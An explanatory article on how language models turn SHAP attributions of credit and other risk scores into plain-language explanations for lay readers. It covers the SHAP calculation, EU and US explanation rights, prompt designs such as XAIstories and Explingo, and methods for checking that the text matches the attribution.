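# Plain-language explanations of black-box risk scores for lay readers

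## Risk scores, feature attributions and the people who must understand them

A plain-language explanation of a risk score is a short text that describes, for someone without statistical training, why a predictive model gave them that score. Banks, employers, schools and hospitals use such models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, resign, fail an exam or return to hospital. The software that calculates the score can also calculate what drove it, but it produces a list of positive and negative decimals that few applicants or patients can interpret. Researchers therefore use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to turn the list into ordinary sentences. Many papers call the resulting text an "XAI narrative", where XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.

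A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for one person. On a loan application, a score of 0.34 means a 34% chance of default. Each applicant will either default or repay, so the number makes sense only across many people. If the score is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, about 34 of every 100 applicants with that score will default.

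The score does not settle what happens to the applicant, because somebody still has to choose a threshold. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained risk models on four public datasets and attached a decision to each. They refused credit from a predicted risk of 0.25, and denied a promotion to employees whose risk of leaving reached 0.4. For pupils at risk of failing the year, a score of 0.1 was enough to bring remedial classes, while law school applicants lost their place only at a 0.5 risk of failing the bar exam. So a score of 0.34 would cost a borrower the loan and send a pupil to extra lessons, and the employee and the future lawyer would notice nothing. (The researchers chose these cut-offs to get enough unfavourable cases for their statistics. A bank would think about what defaults cost it.)

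Some models are easy to follow. A traditional credit scorecard adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for a missed payment, and a clerk can check the sum by hand. The credit model of Van den Bulck and colleagues is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the forest combines the results. Anyone who has the file can print every branch and still not see why one applicant scored 0.34. A black-box model, in this sense, is a predictive model whose users cannot see how it works directly from its formula or code. Secrecy can have the same effect, as when a company sells scores without disclosing the formula.

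Institutions accept this because complicated models often predict better. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that on large datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas any explanation of a complicated model is a second, simpler model that stands in for it.

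Suppose a bank tells an applicant only that her score was 0.34 and that it refuses loans at scores of 0.25 or higher. She cannot tell whether the bank entered the right loan length, whether one of its records is out of date, or whether her age or sex affected the result. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), an umbrella body for more than 40 national consumer groups, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see how a decision was made cannot detect errors or discrimination in it, and so cannot challenge it. Errors can be common, as in the credit study, where the random forest misclassified 24% of its test applicants.

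### How SHAP divides up a score

A feature is one piece of input about a person, such as loan length or age. A feature attribution is a list that shows how much each feature raised or lowered one particular score. The most widely used attributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced; the name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a joint payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this person's score and the average score. The share of feature $i$ is

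$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all the features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the average score the model gives when only the features in $S$ are known. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average score, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front of it is a weight. If the applicant's features were revealed one at a time, in every possible order, the weight would be the share of those orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Real models can rarely score an applicant with missing features, so the software fills them in by averaging over other people's values. How it should do this is one of the disputed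 points about SHAP.

This example uses an invented loan application with details taken from German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The applicant wants to repay over 48 months, has low savings and has no checking account. The average predicted risk is 0.20. Her score is 0.30 when only her loan length is known, 0.27 when only her savings are known, and 0.35 when both are known. Loan length therefore adds 0.10 to the score if it is considered before savings, and 0.08 if it is considered after.

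| Order | Loan length (48 months) | Low savings |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length first | 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 |
| Savings first | 0.35 − 0.27 = +0.08 | 0.27 − 0.20 = +0.07 |
| Average (SHAP value) | **+0.09** | **+0.06** |

With two features the weights in the formula are both one half, and the calculation for loan length is

$$\phi_{\text{loan}}=\tfrac12\,(0.30-0.20)+\tfrac12\,(0.35-0.27)=0.05+0.04=0.09$$

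The order matters because the long loan and the low savings give the model some of the same information about risk. Separately, the two features raise the score by 0.10 and 0.07, a total of 0.17, but together they raise it by only 0.15. SHAP splits the 0.02 difference equally, subtracting 0.01 from each feature's contribution.

Two further parts of the score simply add, by the same amount in any order, so they leave the values for loan length and savings as they were. Having no checking account contributes −0.04, and everything else in the application together contributes +0.03. The whole score is then

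$$0.20+0.09+0.06-0.04+0.03=0.34$$

and the bank, which refuses loans from 0.25 upward, turns her down.

Having no checking account lowers this invented applicant's predicted risk by four percentage points, although most people would expect it to count against her. Real data can show the same pattern. In the German Credit model of Van den Bulck and colleagues, having no checking account pushed toward approval, as did having no or unknown savings and even a credit history labeled "critical". The invented applicant's low savings raise her risk, which matches ordinary expectations more closely. The attribution shows only how far the score moved and in which direction, so a writer who wants to give a reason has to get it from another source.

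Two other parts of the list are easy to misread. The contributions are measured from the average score of 0.20, not from the threshold of 0.25. They add up to the 0.14 difference between the average applicant and this one, but the applicant was refused because their score of 0.34 is 0.09 above the threshold. The +0.03 for "everything else" is a total, which could combine a dozen tiny effects, or one large effect that raised the risk and another that nearly cancelled it.

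There are other ways to divide a score among features, but SHAP owes its standing to a proof by Lundberg and Lee that it is the only method of explaining a score as a sum of contributions that satisfies three conditions. First, the contributions and the base value must add up to the actual score, as they do in the loan example. Second, a feature that is absent from the input must receive a contribution of zero. Third, if the bank replaces its model with one in which loan length makes at least as large a difference in every combination with the other features, the contribution of loan length must not go down. Lundberg and Lee showed that several earlier methods violate the first or third condition.

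Calculating exact SHAP values can take a lot of computing time because the calculation covers every possible group of features, and the 17 features in the 2026 study's credit model form 131,072 groups. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, each SHAP value can be calculated directly as the feature's weight times the difference between this person's value and the average. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP, which Van den Bulck and colleagues used, gives exact values quickly. For other black boxes, the software usually has to estimate the values from a sample.

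None of this makes the output readable for the person concerned. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that loan applicants, job applicants and students cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means or how it compares with the next value on the list. Domain experts, decision makers and regulators typically also lack the statistical literacy that SHAP output requires, according to Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) in *Quality Without Usefulness*. A loan officer who has to justify a refusal may need a plain-language explanation as much as the applicant does.

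### From the world to the reader

A plain-language explanation of a credit risk score depends on several earlier steps. People borrow money and do or do not repay it, and developers fit a model to their records. A method like SHAP turns one of the model's scores into a feature attribution, a language model turns the attribution into text, and somebody reads the text. Errors can arise at every step, and later steps seldom correct them.

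A model can misrepresent the world through ordinary prediction error and because its data are old and narrow. One trained on West German borrowers of the 1970s may be wrong about a borrower today, however well anyone explains it. The attribution then loses information by compressing what the model does. The loan applicant's list contains +0.09 and +0.06, and nobody can work back from those two numbers to the 0.30, 0.27 and 0.35 that produced them. The list therefore no longer shows the overlap between a long loan and low savings.

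Van den Bulck and colleagues print part of an explanation that a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for a German Credit applicant with a predicted risk of 70%. It lists the length of the loan as the strongest factor against the applicant and compares the requested 48 months with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. The balance of the checking account comes second, followed by a credit history that counted in the applicant's favour. This text is much easier to follow than three decimals, but it also contains information that they didn't. The researchers had added the average loan length for approved applicants to the model's instructions alongside the SHAP values, which don't include it. A reader of the finished paragraph cannot tell which parts came from the attribution and which came from elsewhere.

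A correct explanation can still mislead its reader. The reader may assume that a feature that contributes to the score also causes the outcome, or feel more certain of the prediction than a 34% chance warrants. Whether "34%" or a phrase like "fairly likely" serves the reader better is a separate question. Lukassen and colleagues distinguish the quality of an explanation, which one can judge from the text alone, from its usefulness, which depends on what people then understand or decide. Most evaluations of these explanations have measured quality.

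Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the thing it explains. Because there are several links in the chain from model to text, one has to specify which of them the text is faithful to. Faithfulness to the attribution is fairly easy to check by comparing the values, directions and order of importance in the text with those on the list. Faithfulness to the model is harder to check, since the attribution is itself a simplification. For example, the sentence "On their own, your low savings raised your predicted risk by six percentage points" matches the +0.06 on the list. But on their own the savings raise this model's prediction from 0.20 to 0.27, which is seven points, and the six appears only after averaging over orders. The sentence therefore reports the attribution's number correctly but misdescribes the model. One point will hardly matter to the applicant, but the difference could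 be large when features overlap more strongly.

A statement can be faithful in both senses and still be false about the world. If the model is wrong about long loans, a perfectly faithful text will repeat the error.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Most people would readily accept the sentence "You have no checking account, which makes you a riskier borrower," but it is false for this applicant because the feature lowered her score. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. The correct sentence, "Having no checking account slightly lowered your predicted risk," sounds like a mistake. An applicant who sees only the text would probably trust the false sentence and question the correct one. Her sense of what is reasonable misleads her when the model departs from common expectations, which is when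 she most needs an accurate explanation.

In the chain described here, a language model explains a score calculated by separate software. The language model took no part in producing the 0.34 and normally has no access to the random forest, so it works from what the bank gives it and cannot look up anything the attribution left out. But because the attribution exists before the text does, anyone who has both can check one against the other. People also ask language models to explain their own answers, which is a different problem. If a bank asked a chatbot whether to grant a loan and then asked it why, the same system would produce both the decision and the explanation, and the bank would have no separate calculation to check the explanation against.

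### Who is legally owed an explanation

Several EU laws contain some right to an explanation, and two apply most directly to risk scores. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the EU's data protection law and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this requires on 27 February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough; the person should be able to see which of their data were used and how far different data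 would have changed the result. This duty already applies. The second law, the EU's AI Act, adds a right in Article 86 against whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The high-risk category covers credit scoring, education and employment. Under the current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where EU law does not already grant the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR explanation does. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank FPF. The amendment did not postpone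 Article 86 itself, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim under it before then.

In the United States the duty is older, and the part relevant here concerns credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender who turns someone down to send an adverse-action notice with the specific, principal reasons. Those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant missed the qualifying score, so "your 0.34 was above our limit" would not be enough. A circular from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Adverse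 action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), confirmed that the duty holds even when a complex algorithm makes the reasons hard to identify. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, but the duty rests on the Act and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted. For the invented applicant, a notice could properly give the length of the loan and her low savings as reasons. It would be wrong to give her lack of a checking account, even though the lender scored it, because that factor worked in her favour.

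## How a language model turns a score into an explanation

In most systems, software first calculates the risk score and its attribution. A short program then selects the features with the largest contributions and puts them into a prompt, the text of instructions and data that a language model receives. The language model then writes the explanation. It normally cannot consult the risk model, so anything it gets right about a particular applicant has to come from the prompt.

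### Selecting the features

A credit model may use 20 or more features, and most readers would not follow a paragraph that covered them all. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) ranked the features by absolute SHAP value and kept the top four. They also tried giving the language model the full table, but chose the four-feature version for brevity.

This ranking ignores plus and minus signs, so a feature that helped the applicant can appear on the list. The invented loan applicant has contributions of +0.09 for the length of the loan, +0.06 for low savings and −0.04 for having no checking account, with +0.03 for everything else together. If no other single feature moved her score by more than 0.04, a list of three includes the missing checking account, the only named factor in her favour, but a list of two omits it.

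Cutting the list also means that the numbers no longer add up. Her three largest contributions total +0.11, but her score is 0.14 above the average. The gap can be much larger. In a worked example in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts that a household will use 175.44 kilowatt-hours of electricity over the next week, 23.44 above the baseline of 152. The five SHAP values printed with the prompt add up to only 5.35, which leaves about 18 kilowatt-hours unexplained. The generated text lists last week's consumption as the strongest factor, at about 12 kilowatt-hours, but doesn't mention the gap, so a homeowner would not know that most of the difference came from somewhere else.

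### What the prompt contains

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed a prompt with seven parts. The table shows each part filled in for the loan applicant, with an invented average loan length of 21 months.

| Part of the prompt | Content for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Goal | Explain to a loan applicant why the model gave this score |
| Description of SHAP | Each value shows how far a feature moved the score up or down from the average |
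| Dataset | 1,000 German loan applications; the model predicts default |
| Attribution table | Loan length: 48 months (average 21), +0.09. Savings: low, +0.06. Checking account: none, −0.04 |
| Result | Predicted risk 34%, average 20%; all other features together +0.03; the bank refuses loans from 25% |
| Content rules | Make clear how important each feature was and in which direction it worked |
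| Format rules | Running text of about six sentences, without tables or lists |

In the researchers' version, the result line contains only the predicted probability. The version here adds the bank's threshold and the three percentage points left over, because the language model could not otherwise include them in its explanation. The researchers' attribution table also has a short description of each feature. Without the column of averages, the language model has no basis for saying whether 48 months is long for a loan in this dataset. Savings and checking accounts are recorded here as categories, so they have no average. For the text to compare them with other applicants' accounts, a developer has to supply something else, such as the share of applicants in each category.

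The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome it describes, because a feature that raises the chance of default by nine points lowers the chance of repayment by nine. To prevent confusion, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the language model the values for one outcome only, with a rule to describe every contribution in relation to that outcome.

From the prompt in the table, a language model might write:

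> The model estimated a 34% chance that you would not repay this loan, compared with 20% for the average applicant. The length of the loan counted most against you. At 48 months, it is more than twice the average, and it added about nine percentage points to your estimated risk. Your low savings added about six. Having no checking account lowered your estimated risk by about four. Everything else in your application together added about three. The bank refuses loans when the estimated risk is 25% or higher.

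Anyone who has the prompt can check each of these sentences against it. Checking becomes harder under another of the researchers' content rules, which calls for short suggestions about why a feature could have had its effect. The language model might then add that a borrower is more likely to lose a job during a longer loan. This may be true, but nothing in the attribution supports it.

Detailed rules in the prompt improve the explanations. The researchers compared their full prompt with a minimal one that contained the same data and only a brief description of the task. Across four language models, the texts placed features correctly in the order of importance 82 to 93% of the time with the full prompt and 64 to 80% with the minimal one. They gave the correct direction of the effect 96 to 99% of the time with the full prompt and 77 to 92% with the minimal one. In some of the failures, the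 wording was too vague to show the order or direction, which a refused applicant would find about as unhelpful as a mistake.

### From templates to XAIstories

Before large language models existed, software wrote these explanations by using hand-made rules to choose what to mention and then filling in pre-written sentences. One such system, ExpliClas, produced text and charts for classifiers built with WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit. A template such as "[feature] raised your risk by [number] points" prevents the software from making up content, but every applicant gets the same wording and somebody has to write it first. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, generated text from the output of LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Readers rated an explanation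 with the text higher than one without it, but comprehension tests gave no clear result.

The next step was to train a small language model to write the explanations. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei asked eight computer science experts to describe attribution charts in words. The experts wrote 700 texts, but only 469 passed a manual check that they described the chart accurately and answered the questions set. The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, T5 and BART, by continuing their training on those 469 texts.

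In Burton and colleagues' method, a program replaced every feature name with a code such as F4 before the attribution reached the language model, then put the real names back into the finished text. Later systems dropped this step. The researchers used codes so that the models could apply what they had learned from one dataset to another, and could not rely on earlier exposure to a task. A side benefit was that a language model given only "F4, +0.10" has no basis for adding a reason why F4 matters, or for treating the plus sign as implausible. The resulting texts were fluent and largely accurate but rather monotonous, since they mostly listed which features had supported the prediction and which had not.

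Larger language models made the training unnecessary. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, which sends an explanation to GPT-4 with instructions in ordinary English. For SHAP values, the prompt describes the dataset, its features and how SHAP works. It also includes the predicted class and whether the prediction turned out to be correct, which a bank cannot know when it refuses a loan. GPT-4 must then write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made this prediction, using the largest SHAP values and ending with a summary. The prompt includes the full table of feature values and SHAP values, so GPT-4 selects which features to mention.

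Burton and colleagues wanted a description of a chart, whereas XAIstories uses the language model's general knowledge to connect the features in a plausible story. Most of the lay readers surveyed found the results convincing. But the German Credit story that Martens and colleagues print as an example contains a mistake. It says a refused applicant lives in "their own house", while the table above it lists the housing as rented. A reader with only the story would have no reason to doubt this. In a real refusal, the applicant might conclude that the bank had recorded the wrong housing status and dispute an error that was only in the explanation.

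### Explingo

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) tried to control both the style and the accuracy of the text. Their system has two parts, both using the language model GPT-4o. The Narrator writes the explanation, and the Grader scores it. The Narrator's short prompt gives each selected feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, explains that format, and states in a sentence what the model predicts. The user can add a few hand-written explanations as examples of the desired style. Zytek told MIT News (*Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*) that people find it easier to write what they want to see than to define it.

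The Grader uses four measures. Accuracy $A$ is 1 if everything in the text agrees with the attribution, and otherwise 0. Completeness $C$ is 2 if the text mentions every supplied feature with its value and direction, 1 if it mentions every feature but omits some values or directions, and 0 if a feature is missing. Fluency $F$, from 0 to 4, measures how closely the style matches the hand-written examples. Conciseness $S$ also runs from 0 to 4 and comes from a word count. The total is

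$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

so each measure can contribute 4 points and a perfect text scores 16. For conciseness, the user sets a limit of words per feature. With a limit of 20 words and four features, a text of up to 80 words earns 4 points, one of 120 words earns 2, and one of 160 words or more earns nothing.

To test the Grader, the researchers collected 50 texts with known accuracy, some with deliberately wrong values or directions. The Grader agreed with the human label in 96% of cases, catching 15 of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejecting one accurate text. Agreement on completeness was also 96%, on a separate set of 50 texts. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same texts to adjust the Grader's instructions until agreement passed 95%.

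They then generated 2,197 explanations of predictions about house prices, school performance, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. They varied the number of hand-written examples and added machine-written ones that the Grader had scored highly. The table shows the average score out of 4 for each measure.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total (of 16) |
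|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| One hand-written, three machine-written | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

The prompt with one hand-written and three machine-written examples got the highest total score. The prompt without examples came near the bottom, although its texts were perfectly accurate and complete. It lost its points on style, where it had little chance of scoring well because the Grader compared its texts with examples that the Narrator had never seen, and the researchers derived the word limit from those examples too. Accuracy matters more than style to a refused applicant, and with five hand-written examples, average accuracy fell to 78% of the maximum. Zytek and colleagues suggest that longer prompts give the language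 model more opportunity to make mistakes, and that some hand-written examples may have been inaccurate.

Part of the drop came from comparative words such as "larger". In one set of examples, about PDF files, people had written phrases such as "the larger file size", and the Narrator copied them. Every text for that set scored zero on accuracy, even with the best mixtures of examples. The researchers think the Grader marked the comparisons as false because it had no information about typical file sizes. The Narrator had none either, so its comparisons were guesses, and zero was arguably a fair mark. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supply this information with the column of averages in their prompt. Other low marks were wrong. For example, the Grader gave zero to an accurate sentence about why a mushroom was probably poisonous.

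The choice of language model mattered even more. When the researchers gave the Narrator's task to Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that can run on a company's own computers, fluency and conciseness stayed high at 3.91 and 3.81 out of 4, but accuracy dropped to 0.98 and completeness to 1.64. Its explanations read well but were usually wrong, and an applicant could not have told them from accurate ones. Small models have improved since, but a bank that prefers one for cost or privacy would need to check its accuracy separately from its style.

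MIT News also reports that the more guidelines the Explingo team added to control style, the more likely the language model was to introduce errors, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that a detailed prompt works better than a minimal one. The results probably differ because the Explingo guidelines concerned how the text should sound, while the rules in the detailed prompt told the language model to state each feature's importance and direction, which is what Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured.

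### Translating an attribution and guessing without one

In all these systems, other software calculates the attribution and the language model translates it. It would be simpler to skip that calculation, give the language model the loan application and the score of 34%, and ask for the main reasons, but Zytek argues that limiting the model to the wording leaves fewer opportunities for inaccuracies. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for explaining text classifiers, restricts its language model in the same way for the same reason.

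*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2011. Each loan had 24 features, such as income, loan purpose and credit score, and about one in seven ended in default. The researchers trained two risk models: a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each applicant, they ranked the 24 features by importance, using the weights for the logistic regression and SHAP values for XGBoost. The test set contained 500 applicants, half of whom the risk model had classified wrongly. The language models tested were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

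In the first test, the language models received the correct ranking of features and had to reproduce it. Only one of the 3,000 lists they returned contained an error. In that list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

This is much easier than writing an explanation. The language models only had to return a ranked list of names in a fixed computer format. They did not have to state whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, so they could not get that wrong. They were also instructed to copy the order exactly and to ignore any prior knowledge of credit risk. Geng and colleagues note that they did not test deliberately shuffled rankings, which could have shown whether a language model still follows the list when the order looks unreasonable. The result shows that language models can pass on an attribution without losing or rearranging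 anything, but not whether they still do so when they turn it into prose.

In the second test, the researchers withheld the ranking and gave the language models the applicant's 24 feature values and the predicted probability. The models had to name the four features that had contributed most, a realistic number because lenders usually give only a few main reasons for a refusal. The researchers scored each answer by the share of the true top four features it included. Random picks would score about 0.17 (4/24) on average. In a second round, the prompt also contained two solved examples, the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data.

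| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without examples, three of the six averages were below what random picking would score, and the other three were only slightly above it. Of the 2,994 usable answers, half contained none of the four true features, and no answer contained all four. The below-chance results suggest that the language models applied a consistent idea of what matters in lending, and that these risk models worked differently. The two examples helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, probably because the regression's weights are the same for everyone, while a feature's importance in XGBoost can change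 from one applicant to the next. Even in the best case, GPT-4-turbo with two examples named all four features in only 13 of 500 answers.

When the researchers asked for a ranking of all 24 features, Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned a complete list. Without examples, the other two models recovered between 21% and 39% of the true top five features, compared with 21% for random picking. With examples, they recovered between 32% and 61%.

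Newer language models may know more about lending than these three, but that would not solve the problem. The reasons for a score depend on one bank's model, and general knowledge about borrowers does not reveal how that model works. More information about the model's behaviour might help. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model gave faithful explanations without an attribution, after researchers showed it carefully selected examples of the other model's predictions. In the credit study, two extreme cases were not enough. This matters legally for American lenders, because a notice of refusal must give the factors that the lender actually scored. A language model working unaided would mostly give other factors.

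### Which choices change the rated quality

The developer of such a system has to choose a predictive model, an attribution method, a language model and a way of writing the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues varied all four in one experiment. They generated 660 explanations of weekly electricity forecasts for a single French household. The forecasts came from four models, and the prompt included SHAP values, LIME values or no attribution. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3-8B) wrote the explanations, using eight prompting strategies. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

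The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each choice accounts for, measured by a statistic called omega squared. A dash means the researchers found no significant effect.

| Choice | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompting strategy | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Forecasting model | – | 12% | 2% | 2% |
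| SHAP, LIME or no attribution | – | – | 2% | – |

The choice of language model affected the scores most. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, so it rated its own texts, and language models tend to favour their own output. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this bias, but some may remain.

Elaborate prompts improved the ratings little. The best strategy, in which the language model wrote seven drafts and merged them, averaged 4.44. A plain instruction without examples averaged 4.35 at about a seventh of the cost. Asking the language model to reason step by step lowered the ratings to 4.17 without examples and 4.01 with them. The researchers also tested explanations of SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients a specialist can read directly. They were surprised that these explanations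 received lower ratings than those of the three black boxes, two of which made worse forecasts than SARIMAX. They suspect that language models were trained on more text about feature contributions than about the coefficients of such models, but did not test this.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the credit study, because leaving out the attribution hardly changed the ratings. But these ratings don't show that a bank can do without one. The judges were told to assess accuracy using only the information in the prompt, and not to penalise a text for missing information that the prompt had never contained. Texts written without any attribution therefore scored 4.49 for accuracy, almost the same as the 4.53 for texts based on SHAP values. A text could name the wrong reasons for a forecast and still score highly if it repeated the supplied figures correctly. Electricity use is also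 easy to guess about, since most people know that consumption rises in winter and that one week resembles the next. Geng and colleagues compared the language models' answers with the risk model's own attribution, and found that answers written without an attribution did little better than chance.

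## Measuring whether the text matches the attribution

The ratings in the electricity experiment could not show whether a text gave the right reasons. Checking that requires comparing the explanation with its attribution item by item. A person can do this for a few letters, but a bank that sends thousands needs an automatic method. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed one in 2024, and several later studies have adopted it.

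### Reading the text without the answer

A second language model, the extractor, receives the finished explanation, a description of the dataset and a list of all the features, but not the attribution. For each feature that the text mentions, the extractor records its rank (how important the text says it is), its sign (whether the text says it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value, such as 48 months. An ordinary program then compares these entries with the table that the writing model received. The extractor also records any reasons the text gives for a feature's effect, but these can't be checked because the table contains no reasons.

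All three kinds of error can occur in one short text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes an explanation of a pupil's predicted result that gives the wrong figure for how often the pupil goes out, reverses the direction of another feature's effect, and swaps the importance of going out and past failures.

For each of the three quantities, the score is the share of stated entries that are correct:

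$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j\ \text{stated}}\delta(x_j,x_j^{*})$$

Here $n$ is the number of features the extractor found in the text, and $m$ is the number of those features whose quantity the text omits. The entry for feature $j$ is $x_j$, and the correct entry is $x_j^{*}$. The function $\delta$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the loan applicant receives this explanation:

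> Your savings counted most against you. The length of the loan, 48 months, came second. Having no checking account also raised your estimated risk.

The attribution lists loan length first (+0.09), low savings second (+0.06) and the missing checking account third (−0.04). The comparison looks like this, with the text's version before the slash and the correct one after it:

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
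|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1 / 2, wrong | raised / raised, correct | not stated / low |
| Loan length | 2 / 1, wrong | raised / raised, correct | 48 / 48, correct |
| Checking account | 3 / 3, correct | raised / lowered, wrong | none / none, correct |
| **Accuracy** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **2/2** |

The text makes only one mistake about order, but it loses two of the three points for rank. Each feature must be in its exact position to score, and moving savings up to first pushes loan length down to second. A measure based on pairs of features would be milder, because two of the three pairs are in the right order. The text reverses savings and loan length but correctly places both above the checking account. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention Kendall's tau, which is based on such pairs, as a possible replacement.

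The text omits that her savings are low, so that entry drops out of the calculation and value accuracy is 2/2. If the text had included "high savings", the score would have been 2/3. The researchers chose this rule because they let the language model decide which values to mention and did not want to reward texts for being full of numbers. As a result, a vague text cannot lose points for its values. Omitting a whole feature can also leave the scores unchanged. An explanation that described loan length and savings correctly but omitted the checking account would score 100% on all three measures. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the same formula but record separately whether each text mentions the most important features. They also check that the predicted probability in the text is within 0.01 of the model's figure.

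The method misses errors in the size of a contribution because the extractor does not record size. If a text gave the loan length's contribution as 19 percentage points instead of nine, its score would not drop. Rank can also be hard to extract from prose. According to He and Martens, the extracted rank usually follows the order in which features appear. A letter that opened with the good news about the checking account might therefore score badly on rank, unless the wording made clear which factor mattered most.

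### How reliable the extraction is

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, on faulty texts and on mostly correct ones. To get the faulty ones, they shuffled the SHAP values among the four features in each table before GPT-4o wrote the explanation. They then checked the resulting 60 texts against the original tables, and the method flagged all of them.

For the second test, members of the research team wrote 60 explanations by hand. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven of these contained a mistake or were too ambiguous to show a rank or direction, and one was correct. The researchers assumed the remaining 52 were correct, so by that count the method wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct texts.

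These figures are rough. The researchers assumed that all 60 shuffled texts contained errors, but a random shuffle of four values has a 1 in 24 chance of leaving them all in place. A shuffle also tends to misplace several features, and the extractor had to notice only one of them to flag the text. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence that the extractor would notice a single wrong direction in an otherwise correct letter, which is the more likely error in practice. Both tests covered rank and sign but not values. The researchers say more thorough experiments are needed.

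Van den Bulck and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.20 as the extractor so that it would not be reading texts by its own model family. They read 100 texts, five for each combination of writing model and dataset, and compared them with the extractor's entries. The entries for 94 texts were entirely correct. Three of the six errors concerned values, and the others were a wrong sign, a wrong selection of the top three features and a missed predicted probability.

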